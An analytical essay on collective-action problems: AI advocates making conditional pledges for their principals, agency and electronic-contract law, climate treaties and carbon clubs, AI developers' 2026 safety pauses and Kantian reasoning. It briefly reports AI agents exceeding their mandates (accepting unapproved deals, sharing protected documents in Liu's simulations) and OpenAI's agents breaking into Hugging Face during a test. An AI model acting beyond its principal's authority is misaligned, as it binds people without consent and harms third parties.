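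Oechssler mentions ordinary contracts and, for governments, national laws as other ways to make a commitment binding. According to *Conditional Recall* (2025), legal contracts leave gaps and cost money to enforce, reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players, and a mediator may pursue its own interests. Owners can also change an agent's code after others have inspected it. Courts would still have to deal with faulty code, false measurements and disputes over whether an advocate had the authority to commit its principal.

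Taxpayers already cover part of the cost of courts. The meters, auditors and coordinating software also need funding, and each beneficiary would rather let the others pay. When people contribute only money, the contract could deduct a fee if the deal succeeds. In the game with 100 people, a fee of 1 unit each would still leave everyone with 49. But with only 21 contributors, each gains half a unit, so the same fee would exceed the gain from joining.

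## Whether a loyal agent may bind its principal

An advocate that can make binding conditional promises still needs its principal's permission to make them. In a riverside town of 10,000 residents, for example, the council wants to borrow money for a flood wall and asks each resident to pledge €50 a year for ten years, on condition that at least 80% of residents do the same. One resident, Hanna, has an advocate that could sign for her, but she has never mentioned floods to it.

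Suppose the wall is worth €120 a year to each resident. If the town builds it, Hanna gains €70 a year as a signer and €120 as a free rider. As with the filter, signing makes her better off only if she is pivotal, which here means that exactly 7,999 others sign. If each of the others has an 80% chance of signing, there is about a 1% chance that she is pivotal and about a 50% chance that the wall goes ahead without her. Signing would therefore cost her about €24 a year on average.

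### What the advocate is loyal to

Kapoor and colleagues want advocates to act only in their users' interests, but "interests" can mean several things, and what Hanna's advocate should do depends on which of them it follows:

| What the advocate is loyal to | What it knows about Hanna | Should it sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Her instructions | She has asked it only to pay her household bills | No |
| Her present wishes | She is short of money this month and would refuse if asked | No |
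| Her long-run interests | She owns a ground-floor flat by the river and plans to stay | Only if the wall is likely to depend on her |
| Her moral and civic values | She votes for higher flood spending and thinks people should pay their share | Probably |

An advocate that follows only Hanna's instructions leaves her in control, but it will overlook every scheme she hasn't thought of. Her present wishes may reflect a bad month, though overriding them for her long-term good would be paternalistic. Her values are the hardest to infer. Someone who votes for a flood tax wants everyone to pay, but may still object to paying voluntarily while up to 2,000 neighbours contribute nothing.

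Hanna may have reason to sign if she cares about her neighbours. If the wall depends on her signature, the other residents together gain about €800,000 a year from it. A 1% chance of that has an expected value of about €8,000 a year to them in total, so she should sign if a euro for a neighbour is worth more than about 0.3 cents to her.

But suppose a survey shows that 90% of residents will sign. The town will then almost certainly build the wall whatever Hanna does, so concern for her neighbours' safety gives her little reason to pledge. She would still have a reason if she thought it unfair to let them pay for her, or if she judged whether an act is moral by what would happen if everyone did it. Her advocate would need to know both how much she cares about others and in what way.

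The principal's voting record alone isn't enough to justify a ten-year pledge, so the advocate should ask her. If it can't reach her in time, declining is unlikely to affect whether the wall gets built. But if thousands of advocates decline for the same reason, the town won't reach the 80% threshold. It would be better for principals to decide in advance what their advocates may sign.

### Before and after the town builds the wall

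Even if Hanna agrees, she may later want to get out. Suppose the bank will lend only against 8,000 firm pledges, and hers is the last one needed. By binding herself she gains €700 over the ten years. But once the wall is up, she could stop paying after the first year, keep the protection and save €450. The bank knows that the other signers could do the same.

If Hanna can cancel her pledge at any time, it is worth little to the bank or her neighbours, but if she can never cancel it, she is bound even if she loses her job or moves away. Her advocate's loyalty doesn't resolve this, because an advocate that always follows her current wishes would help her sign and then help her leave if she changed her mind. Other people need something that neither she nor her advocate can undo, such as an enforceable contract or money in escrow.

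### Authority and revocation

US agency law is a useful guide to the questions a court would face over a pledge in a European town, although it would not govern the pledge. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, summarises this law in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Under section 2.02, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct towards it specify or imply. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* gives the example of a request to repair some brakes, which implies permission to use a particular socket, but hardly to open a laboratory for new braking technology. Hanna's request to pay her household bills probably doesn't imply permission for a ten-year pledge.

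The pledge may still bind her if she led the council to believe that her advocate could sign. Lawyers call this apparent authority. For example, she might have registered the advocate on the council's website while privately telling it never to make pledges. According to Alexi's *Contract Formation*, the law may place this risk on the principal because she was better able to investigate whether the agent was trustworthy. That reasoning is weaker for AI because, as Lange (2026) points out in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, users have no access to an assistant's training data or evaluations and can't verify for themselves that it operates in their interests.

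Hanna can normally withdraw her advocate's authority at any time. Section 2356 of California's Civil Code, in the 2010 text on Justia, ends an agent's power when the principal revokes it, dies or loses the capacity to make contracts. But a deal still binds her if the other side made it in good faith without actually knowing of the revocation. Authority can also end without any message from her. Section 3.09 in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* ends an agent's authority once the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Hanna lost her job and her advocate knew, it might have to stop making new pledges at once.

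Withdrawing an advocate's authority doesn't cancel a contract it had authority to sign. Hanna can therefore end a series of yearly pledges by telling her advocate to stop signing them, but she can't end a ten-year pledge that way.

The law lets a principal grant irrevocable authority when it protects someone else's claim. In an example from *Irrevocable Agencies* on Garrett Ham's blog, John borrows $10,000 from Stacy and appoints her to sell a property of his to repay the debt. He can't revoke that power because it secures her repayment. Hanna's advocate has no such claim on her, but she could perhaps give the flood fund itself the power to draw €50 a year from her account, as security for her pledge.

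### Contracts that no human has read

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is the main state law in the US on contracts made by software. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which enacts the Act's rule on automated transactions, lets two electronic agents form a contract even if "no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. Hanna therefore couldn't escape the pledge merely because she had never seen it. The Act covers business, commercial and governmental matters, so it would probably apply to a pledge to a council.

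The Act's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters foresaw software that could learn and modify its own instructions, and left courts room to adapt.

Section 10 of the Act lets an individual undo her own mistake in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. If Hanna typed €500 instead of €50 on the council's automated site, she might be able to cancel, provided she reported the error promptly and hadn't benefited from the deal. This right doesn't cover errors that software makes, so if her own advocate made a bad decision, she would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

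The UN Commission on International Trade Law, UNCITRAL (2025), takes a similar approach in its *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which has no force until a country enacts it. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, the article attributes each action to the person who uses the system to perform it, even if the outcome was unexpected.

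Article 8, which is optional, offers some protection. The council couldn't rely on the pledge if Hanna could not reasonably have expected it and the council knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. This would rarely help with a pledge of €50, which looks normal to the council. It might help with a pledge of €5,000 a year from someone with a modest income.

### When the advocate misjudges

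Suppose the advocate signs the pledge because it wrongly infers that Hanna would approve. A court that treats the advocate like a human agent will ask whether it exceeded its authority, and Hanna may owe nothing. If the court treats it as a tool instead, that question hardly arises, and the pledge probably binds her. UNCITRAL calls automated systems tools with no will of their own, but adds that article 7 isn't intended to displace the law of agency. Its drafters also considered a rule on what a person intends or knows when her software acts, but left the question to judges.

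Hanna could also become bound later, because a principal can ratify an unauthorised contract through her words or conduct. In an ordinary sale, keeping the goods is good evidence that the buyer accepts the deal. But Hanna can't return her share of a flood wall, so living behind it shouldn't count as ratification. It is less clear what a court should infer if she lets several payments go through because she never reads her advocate's reports.

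If the pledge stands, someone has to bear the loss. UNCITRAL leaves any claim against the software's provider to other law. Riedl and Desai argue in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to their principals unless this would break the law. They add that a company's secret instructions to an agent may violate that loyalty if they conflict with the user's instructions. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that a doctor or other human fiduciary (someone legally required to act in another person's interests) can face heavy financial penalties for disloyalty. An AI agent has no money of its own to pay such penalties.

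Lange argues that a developer that designs an assistant so that users come to rely on it owes those users loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and can breach these duties without harming anyone. A developer that secretly set its advocates to sign civic pledges might therefore wrong Hanna even if the wall saved her home.

These are proposals, and the law may take years to settle. Even for contracts between businesses, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is only a working draft, which the European Law Institute had not approved as of May 2026.

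### Designing the mandate

Hanna could avoid many of these disputes by setting clear limits in advance, if her advocate kept to them. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on simulated bargains such as refunds and second-hand sales. Each simulated principal told the agent which deals it could accept alone, which it had to ask about and which it had to refuse. In 2–23% of episodes, depending on the model, the agent accepted a deal it should have asked about or shared a protected document without approval. When the principal tightened the limit midway, 13% of the later agreements met the old limit but not the new one.

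The models had at most about 120 billion parameters and mostly ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger ones may do better. Liu also tested one model with separate code that checked binding actions, and the code stopped nearly all of the model's unauthorised agreements. Enforcing a spending limit in the same way would be more sensible than relying on the model's judgement.

Hanna might authorise up to €100 a year for local projects that at least 80% of residents join. Her advocate could then sign for the flood wall at once, and the council could count on the signature. But she would have agreed to a type of project without considering this one. She should also keep the €100 limit private. In Liu's simulations, a rule-based agent that revealed its principal's limit lost the whole gain from bargaining, because the other side then offered exactly that limit. The council needs proof only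 that the mandate covers €50.

Requiring the advocate to confirm each new kind of pledge with its principal gives clearer consent. The advocate would ask Hanna about flood defence once and handle similar requests itself afterwards. In Liu's simulations, the principal always answers, but real people ignore messages. If 85% of the town would agree to the pledge but a tenth of those people never reply, only 76.5% sign, too few for the wall to be built. The council could count silence as agreement, but then confirmation would add little to consent.

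A cooling-off period would let Hanna change her mind after her advocate signs. If the council announces that 8,500 people have signed and then gives everyone 14 days to withdraw, each signer can see that the wall will probably go ahead without her, but it won't if more than 500 withdraw. The council could instead keep the count secret until the 14 days are over, so that people can reconsider without knowing whether they can safely free-ride.

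None of this helps someone whose circumstances change in the fifth year, so the pledge could release residents who lose their jobs or leave town. If 5% of signers qualified immediately, the council would need about 8,420 signatures instead of 8,000. Collecting a few hundred more signatures seems worthwhile to make a ten-year commitment easier to accept, although the council would also have to check each claim.

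Hanna could also leave such decisions to a residents' association whose members vote on projects and accept the result. The bank would have a single borrower, but she might have to pay for projects she voted against. *New Perspectives on AI Agentiality and Democracy* (Reisman and Whitt, 2024) argues that AI agents should faithfully serve communities as well as individuals, and expects a broader alignment to emerge as these agents negotiate. But the association's agent would try to recruit Hanna, while her own might advise her to let the other members pay for the wall. The association could encourage her to join by offering members-only benefits, such as cheaper flood insurance.

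## Climate agreements and AI safety standards

Hanna's town could enforce her pledge in court. Governments that promise one another to cut emissions have no such court, but they do have skilled and loyal representatives, with scientists and lawyers behind them. Climate talks are therefore a reasonable test of what good representation achieves by itself. (The test isn't perfect, because a diplomat is loyal to a government, which may neglect its own citizens.)

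### Why stable treaties are small

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that no third party can enforce. Such a treaty lasts only if each member does at least as well by staying as by leaving.

A simplified version of his model has ten identical countries. Each unit of emissions that one of them cuts is worth 1 to every country, and each further unit costs more than the last:

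payoff = total cuts by all ten − (own cut)² / 2

A country acting alone cuts emissions by 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gains. If all ten countries do this, each ends with a net gain of 9.5. If they maximise their joint gain instead, each cuts 10 units and ends with a net gain of 50.

Suppose some countries sign a treaty and cut by the amount that is best for the members as a group. With three members, each unit cut is worth 3 to the group, so each member cuts 3 units, while countries outside the treaty still cut 1.

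| Members | Each member's payoff | Payoff of a member who leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

The largest stable treaty has three members and secures only about 12% of the possible gain. With 200 countries the possible gain is far larger, but the largest stable treaty still has three members and secures about 0.03% of it. Barrett likewise concludes that these agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

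Large treaties can be stable in models like this, but mostly when there is little to gain from them. In the game with 100 people, the stable contract had 21 contributors because a smaller group would lose by giving. If the fund paid each person only 0.0125 for every unit given, the stable contract would have 81 contributors, but each unit would produce a total benefit of 1.25 units. If the fund paid each person 0.4, each unit would produce a total benefit of 40 units, but only three people would contribute.

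Countries meet repeatedly, so they could punish a member that cheats. In the example with ten countries, a member that cuts 1 unit instead of 10 gains 40.5 that year. If the other nine respond by cutting only 1 unit each for a year, each of them loses 40.5. They would rather forgive, and the cheat knows this. Barrett's second model therefore allows only punishments that the countries wouldn't want to renegotiate. FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, has published a version in which the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation varies a great deal with costs and benefits, and even endless repetition may not be enough to sustain it.

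Real treaties have more than three members. The average environmental agreement has 25 countries, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. Karp and Simon point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (2012) that the consensus on small coalitions rests on examples with particular formulas, so the exact size those examples predict shouldn't be taken too seriously.

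Members of a large treaty may also promise less. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) shows that a coalition can be large, and grow over time, if its members cooperate only partly. The same is true in the simple example. Suppose each member cuts 1 unit plus two-ninths of a unit for every other member. Then all ten countries can belong, and none gains by leaving. Each cuts 3 units and ends with 25.5. This treaty achieves about 40% of the possible gain, much more than a strict treaty among three. But with 200 countries, a treaty weak enough to keep everyone in would again have each country cut 3 units, when the best amount is 200. The Kyoto Protocol looks somewhat like this. According to Harstad, 35 countries committed in its first period to cutting emissions by an average of 5% from 1990 levels.

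### Trade penalties and a common carbon price

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a club of countries that adopt a common carbon price and penalize countries that don't by putting a tariff on imports from them. It finds that without penalties, only coalitions that cut emissions very little are stable, but that small trade penalties can hold together a large coalition that cuts them a lot.

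Suppose some of the ten countries form a club that requires each member to cut 5 units. Joining costs a country 12 more than acting alone but gains it only 4, so it loses 8 however many others belong. Suppose each member also imposes a tariff that costs an outsider 2. With three members, an outsider loses 6 in tariffs, which is less than 8, so it stays out. With five, it would lose 10 by staying out, so it joins, and the rest follow. Once all ten belong, each has a net benefit of 37.5.

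The club needs enough founding members to get started, as an assurance contract does, but it also penalises those who stay out, so its members don't have to threaten to abandon the public good. The example leaves out the tariffs' cost to members and the risk that outsiders retaliate.

MacKay and his colleagues begin with the level of ambition. *How to design climate negotiations*, their summary of MacKay, Cramton and colleagues (2015), argues that individual commitments and reviews won't solve the problem, but that a common commitment of the form "I will if you will" can. MacKay and his colleagues favour a global carbon price.

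The ten countries show why this might work. A carbon price of 5 leads a country to cut 5 units. A government that chooses a price only for itself will choose 1. If it chooses a price that will apply to all ten, it will choose 10, because each unit it cuts now brings nine more from the others. A country that cares half as much about the climate would choose 0.5 for itself and 5 for everyone. The countries would still have to agree on a price, but each would ask for a much higher one than it would choose alone. Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft explain in *An International Carbon-Price Commitment Promotes Cooperation* that each party knows it has to contribute only if all the others follow the same rule. Governments could still choose how to put the price into effect.

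A common price gives countries a reason to be ambitious, but it doesn't give them a reason to join. If one country out of ten refuses, the other nine can't credibly threaten to abandon the scheme. So the scheme probably also needs something like Nordhaus's tariffs.

### The Paris Agreement and border charges in late 2026

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own target, and there is no common carbon price or penalty. *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club* (Pomerleau, 2020) notes that the United States could leave without any consequences under the agreement. The United States gave notice in 2019, and President Trump started a new withdrawal in 2025. *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* (Vasilopoulos) cites a UN estimate that current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming this century, well above the agreement's upper limit of 2°C.

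The 31st UN climate summit, held in Antalya in November 2026, ended without an overall agreement, the first to do so since Copenhagen in 2009. Negotiators continued for almost 50 hours after the scheduled close, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The EU, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a draft that didn't mention fossil fuels. Vasilopoulos reports that Russia and 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia were the main opponents of any explicit reference to phasing them out. The Saudi negotiator represented Arab nations loyally, but made agreement harder, by arguing that they had caused less than 2% of past emissions and that rich countries should bear most of the responsibility.

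Free riding explains only part of this. The rejected text was a political statement that wouldn't have forced anyone to cut emissions, and much of the quarrel was about who should pay. Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* reports that countries also adopted 46 narrower decisions, including some on carbon markets. But the talks on cutting emissions produced no decision. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) cites an Indian think tank's account that Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft. Since decisions need consensus, a country that doesn't want to contribute can also stop the others from reaching one.

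The nearest thing to a climate club is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which has charged importers since January 2026. Mondaq's *European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* explains that importers must buy certificates for the emissions from making certain products, such as steel, cement and fertiliser, at a price linked to the EU's carbon market. They can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid at home.

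Suppose the EU price is €80 a tonne and a Turkish steelmaker has paid €20. The importer owes the remaining €60. If Türkiye raised its own price to €80, the importer would owe nothing and the money would stay in Türkiye. This is a small step towards an "I will if you will" agreement. Under rules described in SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, the deduction covers only what the producer actually paid after free allowances and refunds. The foreign scheme must also cover goods sold at home, so a carbon price that applies only to exports doesn't qualify.

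There are some signs that it works. Türkiye adopted binding rules for its emissions market in August 2026. *Navigating The 2026 Carbon Frontier* (2026), by the law firm Hergüner Bilgen Üçer, presents these rules as part of the country's response to EU policy. The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* reports that Iceland and Norway will apply the border charge to their imports from January 2027, although both already had close ties to the EU.

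However, a border charge is a much weaker incentive than a club's penalty. It applies only to the carbon in certain goods, while *What Is a Climate Club?* describes a club that makes access to its markets depend on adopting the carbon price. A producer with several plants can also send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. EU institutions were negotiating rules against this in autumn 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026).

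*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour, 2025) estimates that even the best possible carbon border taxes would deliver only 3.4% of what an ideal global carbon price could achieve, while a climate club could deliver 33–68%. The 3.4% estimate may be too low for the EU's carbon border tax if many governments respond as Türkiye did, but the gap between border taxes and a climate club is very large.

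### When one AI developer's caution benefits everyone

AI companies are also well represented, and they face a similar problem when they decide how long to test a powerful model before training or releasing it.

Suppose there are four developers, and a six-week delay costs a developer 10 in lost business if the others don't wait. The extra testing lowers the expected harm from accidents and misuse by 2 for each developer and by much more for the rest of the world. A developer that cares only about its profits won't delay, because it would lose 10 to save itself 2.

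Much of that 10 isn't a loss to society, though, because customers who would have bought from the cautious company buy from its rivals instead. If all four companies delay together, each might lose only 4, because none falls behind. Each would also avoid 8 in expected harm, so all four would gain. But any one of them would gain more by carrying on while the other three wait.

So far this is ordinary free riding. But a developer also has private reasons to be careful, which a country cutting emissions mostly lacks. It may have to pay damages if its model hurts someone. Its reputation may also suffer, and customers and job applicants may prefer a company they trust. If avoiding liability is worth 3 to the developer and a better reputation is worth 6, these bring its total benefit from a delay to 11. The delay costs 10, so the developer will delay even if nobody else does.

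Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example of reputational pressure in his second essay on this subject. As quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and claims that other companies then become much more interested in those practices. thezvi points out that candidates might name a practice just to show that they fit in. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability law but thinks it isn't enough to ensure safety. That seems right for the worst accidents, since a company can't pay more than it owns.

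The benefit of caution also depends on what rivals do. In 2022 Anthropic held back its first chatbot, Claude, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway. Time's *Inside Anthropic* reports that holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. It quotes Amodei as saying he suspects the decision was right but "it's not totally clear-cut".

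### What developers promised in 2026

During 2026, AI developers and governments adopted several measures that were meant to restrain the race, but outsiders can enforce few of them:

| Measure | Form of the commitment | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revised scaling policy | Conditional on its lead over competitors | Anthropic |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | Unilateral | Anthropic, though evaluators may publish their findings |
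| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | Promised in reply to Anthropic | OpenAI |
| White House accord | Joint and voluntary | Nobody, in law |
| Anthropic's training delay | Unilateral | Anthropic |
| Illinois' audit law | Compulsory | The state |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels until the company had strong enough safeguards. Time reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar policies, which is some evidence that one company's promise can encourage others. But in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of the policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

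This policy differs from the conditional commitments described earlier because it depends on a rival's position, not on what the rival promises. If two companies with this policy are level with each other, neither has to pause, even though both might have accepted a joint pause. A promise from each company to pause if the other does would cover that case.

Many AI workers have asked for a way to make such promises. In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement from July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduces the statement, which describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. The statement commits nobody to slowing down, and its signers disagree with one another. The Decoder's *Frontier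 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower AI progress so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that companies admit independent evaluators, that developers in democratic countries agree on common standards, and that governments then seek global coordination. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting evaluators. Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) reports that the evaluators would get a badge, a company laptop and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish their findings, and Anthropic could remove only material that was sensitive for security, legal or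 commercial reasons.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that "we will do the same" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Anthropic hadn't made its own promise depend on this, so under a simple free-rider model, OpenAI would enjoy the benefit and promise nothing. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down, and refusing would have looked bad. By December, thezvi judged that the companies were doing useful things with evaluators but not giving them the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

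Later in September, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A company that violates it may be embarrassed but faces no penalty under the accord.

### Pausing alone

OpenAI and Anthropic have both gone beyond promises by pausing or delaying training. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*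 reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety.

Barrett's model fits AI safety better than the game with 100 people does. If AI safety were like that game, neither company would have paused. In Barrett's model, each country cuts 1 unit without a treaty, although 10 would be best for everyone. The pauses therefore show that private reasons for caution can produce some restraint, but not that companies will restrain themselves as much as the rest of the world would want.

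OpenAI's reasons were fairly obvious, since a company whose agents have just attacked another business risks lawsuits, new regulation and more attacks. Anthropic's delay is stronger evidence against the simple prediction. Amodei called six weeks substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller experiments continue during the delay and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

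Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have seen caution as good for business, or expected stricter rules to hurt Anthropic's competitors more. One day's trading isn't enough to tell which, and it is weak evidence of what would happen if a rival used the six weeks to take the lead.

### Making everyone take part

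Amodei doubts that voluntary measures are enough. UA.News quotes him as writing that the only way to ensure widespread compliance is "to enshrine it in law". His November proposals for federal legislation include risk assessments, compulsory testing and evaluators inside companies. Regulators could also block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Companies covered by such a law could not opt out, so a cautious developer would no longer have to worry that its domestic rivals will skip the same tests.

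However, a developer that has to hire an auditor will prefer a lenient one, which gives auditors who want more work a reason to be lenient. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes an earlier Anthropic proposal to rate evaluators, assign them to companies, and bar those with financial ties to the developer. Companies could still technically comply with the law by writing uninformative reports. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate one for its real decisions.

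Companies could also agree among themselves to slow down, but US competition law may forbid it. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*, and Congress is considering a bill that would protect companies that work together on safety.

Neither a US law nor an agreement among US companies would bind developers in China. Qubit reports that Amodei would slow down only as far as the American lead allows, and that he wants to protect this lead by continuing to withhold advanced chips from China. Climate clubs also restrict trade, but any country can avoid their tariffs by adopting the carbon price. If the US withholds chips whether or not Chinese developers slow down, the restrictions may preserve the American lead, but they give those developers no reason to slow down.

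## Universalization, Kantian equilibrium and team reasoning

Contracts, tariffs and laws change what a principal gains by contributing, but her advocate still chooses what is best for her, given what others do. Philosophers and economists have proposed other ways for an agent to choose. Some of these lead to contributions even when nobody can enforce a contract, but an advocate that uses them may have to accept a loss on its principal's behalf.

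### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Someone who universalizes judges an action by what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. Becoming a dentist passes this test, even though society would collapse if everyone did it, because everyone is already free to become one and most people don't want to.

The idea is usually traced to Immanuel Kant. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) tested whether ordinary people reason this way. Participants read about a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish. A new hook would let each catch far more fish. One or two people can use it without harm, but if more than seven do, the fish die out. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

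When none of the others were interested in the hook, 76% of participants thought it acceptable for John to use it. When all of them would have liked to use it but held back to protect the fish, only 44% thought so. John does no harm in either case, so the actual consequences of his action can't explain the difference.

In another experiment, each participant judged several versions of the story. Of the participants, 55% always accepted John's choice and 18% always rejected it. The other 27% became stricter as more people wanted the hook, mostly around the point where the fish population would start to suffer. So only a minority clearly universalized, and they were judging a fictional fisherman, which is easier than paying for something themselves.

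Universalization also permits some free riding. Hanna's flood wall needs pledges from 8,000 of the town's 10,000 residents. If only 1,500 would rather not pledge, they could all feel free to refuse and the town would still build the wall, so Hanna could refuse too. If 3,000 would rather not, the wall would fall short of pledges, so she should pledge. Her advocate would have to know how many residents would rather not pledge, and each of them has a reason to hide that preference.

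### Wanting everyone to change in proportion

The economist John Roemer formalized a similar idea. When everyone is in the same position, his Kantian player chooses the strategy she would most like everyone to follow. In the game with 100 people, if everyone gives s units, each ends up with 10 + 4s, so she gives all 10.

People who differ may not want the same contribution from everyone. Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, therefore has each player consider changing all contributions by the same factor. If she thinks about halving her own, she imagines everyone else halving theirs. The contributions are in Kantian equilibrium if nobody would like to rescale them. (They have to be above zero, because rescaling nothing changes nothing.)

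The two-person economy from the section on staying out shows how this works. Person 1 has b = 2 and starts with 3 units, and person 2 has b = 3 and starts with 4. If both multiply their contributions by r, someone who was giving g has

utility = starting units − r × g + b × ln(r × public good)

When r is 1, a small increase in r costs her g and gains her b for each unit of the increase. She wants no change exactly when g = b, so the Kantian contributions are 2 and 3:

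| Contributions of persons 1 and 2 | Person 1's utility | Person 2's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian: 2 and 3 | 4.22 | 5.83 |
| Both halved: 1 and 1.5 | 3.83 | 5.25 |
| Both raised by a fifth: 2.4 and 3.6 | 4.18 | 5.78 |
| Nash: 0 and 3 | 5.20 | 4.30 |

The Kantian outcome is efficient, meaning that no other set of contributions would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. With 5 units of the good, another unit would be worth 2/5 to person 1 and 3/5 to person 2, which together equal its cost. Roemer's *How we cooperate* (2018) proves more generally that Kantian outcomes are efficient if each player's contribution always helps the others, or always harms them, as in overfishing.

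But person 1 does better in the Nash equilibrium, where she gives nothing because person 2 will buy 3 units anyway. The Kantian rule leaves her 0.98 worse off and person 2 better off by 1.53. Her loyal advocate would therefore refuse it without a side payment of at least 0.98. Person 2 would benefit from the deal at any payment below 1.53, but has only 1 left after contributing. The rule sets how much of the good to buy, but the two advocates still have to bargain over who pays.

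This is also the outcome of the Lindahl rule that Saijo and Yamato studied. In *Kant and Lindahl*, Roemer and Silvestre (2023) show that the proportional Kantian rule and a standard form of Lindahl cost sharing are fundamentally equivalent. The Kantian rule therefore has the same participation problem.

Roemer has applied the idea to climate change. Firms would pay for their emissions into a global fund, which would divide all the money among countries. Each country would then name the level of world emissions it wants given its share, and in equilibrium they would all name the same level. A central body could calculate this outcome if countries didn't find it themselves. However, Nishimura (2025), in *Kantian Equilibrium, Income Inequality, and Global Public Goods*, warns that efficient schemes like this can leave some countries worse off than if nobody had cooperated. In that model, trade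 in emission permits may not transfer enough money to poorer countries to make them better off. Roemer allows for extra transfers between countries, but governments would have to negotiate those as well.

Kantian players don't always cooperate fully either. Roemer (2006) finds in *Kantian Allocations* that they do so only if the rewards are large enough. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0, two players who cooperate with the same probability do best by always cooperating. But if a lone defector got 5, they would do best by cooperating only 75% of the time, since the average of 5 and 0 is more than the 2 each gets when both cooperate.

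### What should we do, and what is my part?

Suppose two advocates must each choose a data format for a shared flood-warning system. If both choose format A, each principal gains 2. If both choose B, each gains 1, and if they choose differently, neither gains anything. A is better for both principals, but an advocate that considers only its best response to the other's choice should pick B if it expects the other to pick B. The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed an account of how people solve this problem. A team reasoner first asks what "we" should do, which here is to choose A, and then does her part. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* discusses a similar "we-reasoning" alongside universalization, which it likens to working out what everyone could agree to.

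Team members' parts don't have to be equal or proportional. In the two-person economy, a team would buy 5 units, but either person could pay for most of them. In Sugden's version, members look for an arrangement that benefits all of them, such as the earlier split in which person 1 pays only 1.01 units. Her advocate could accept that split much more easily than the Kantian one.

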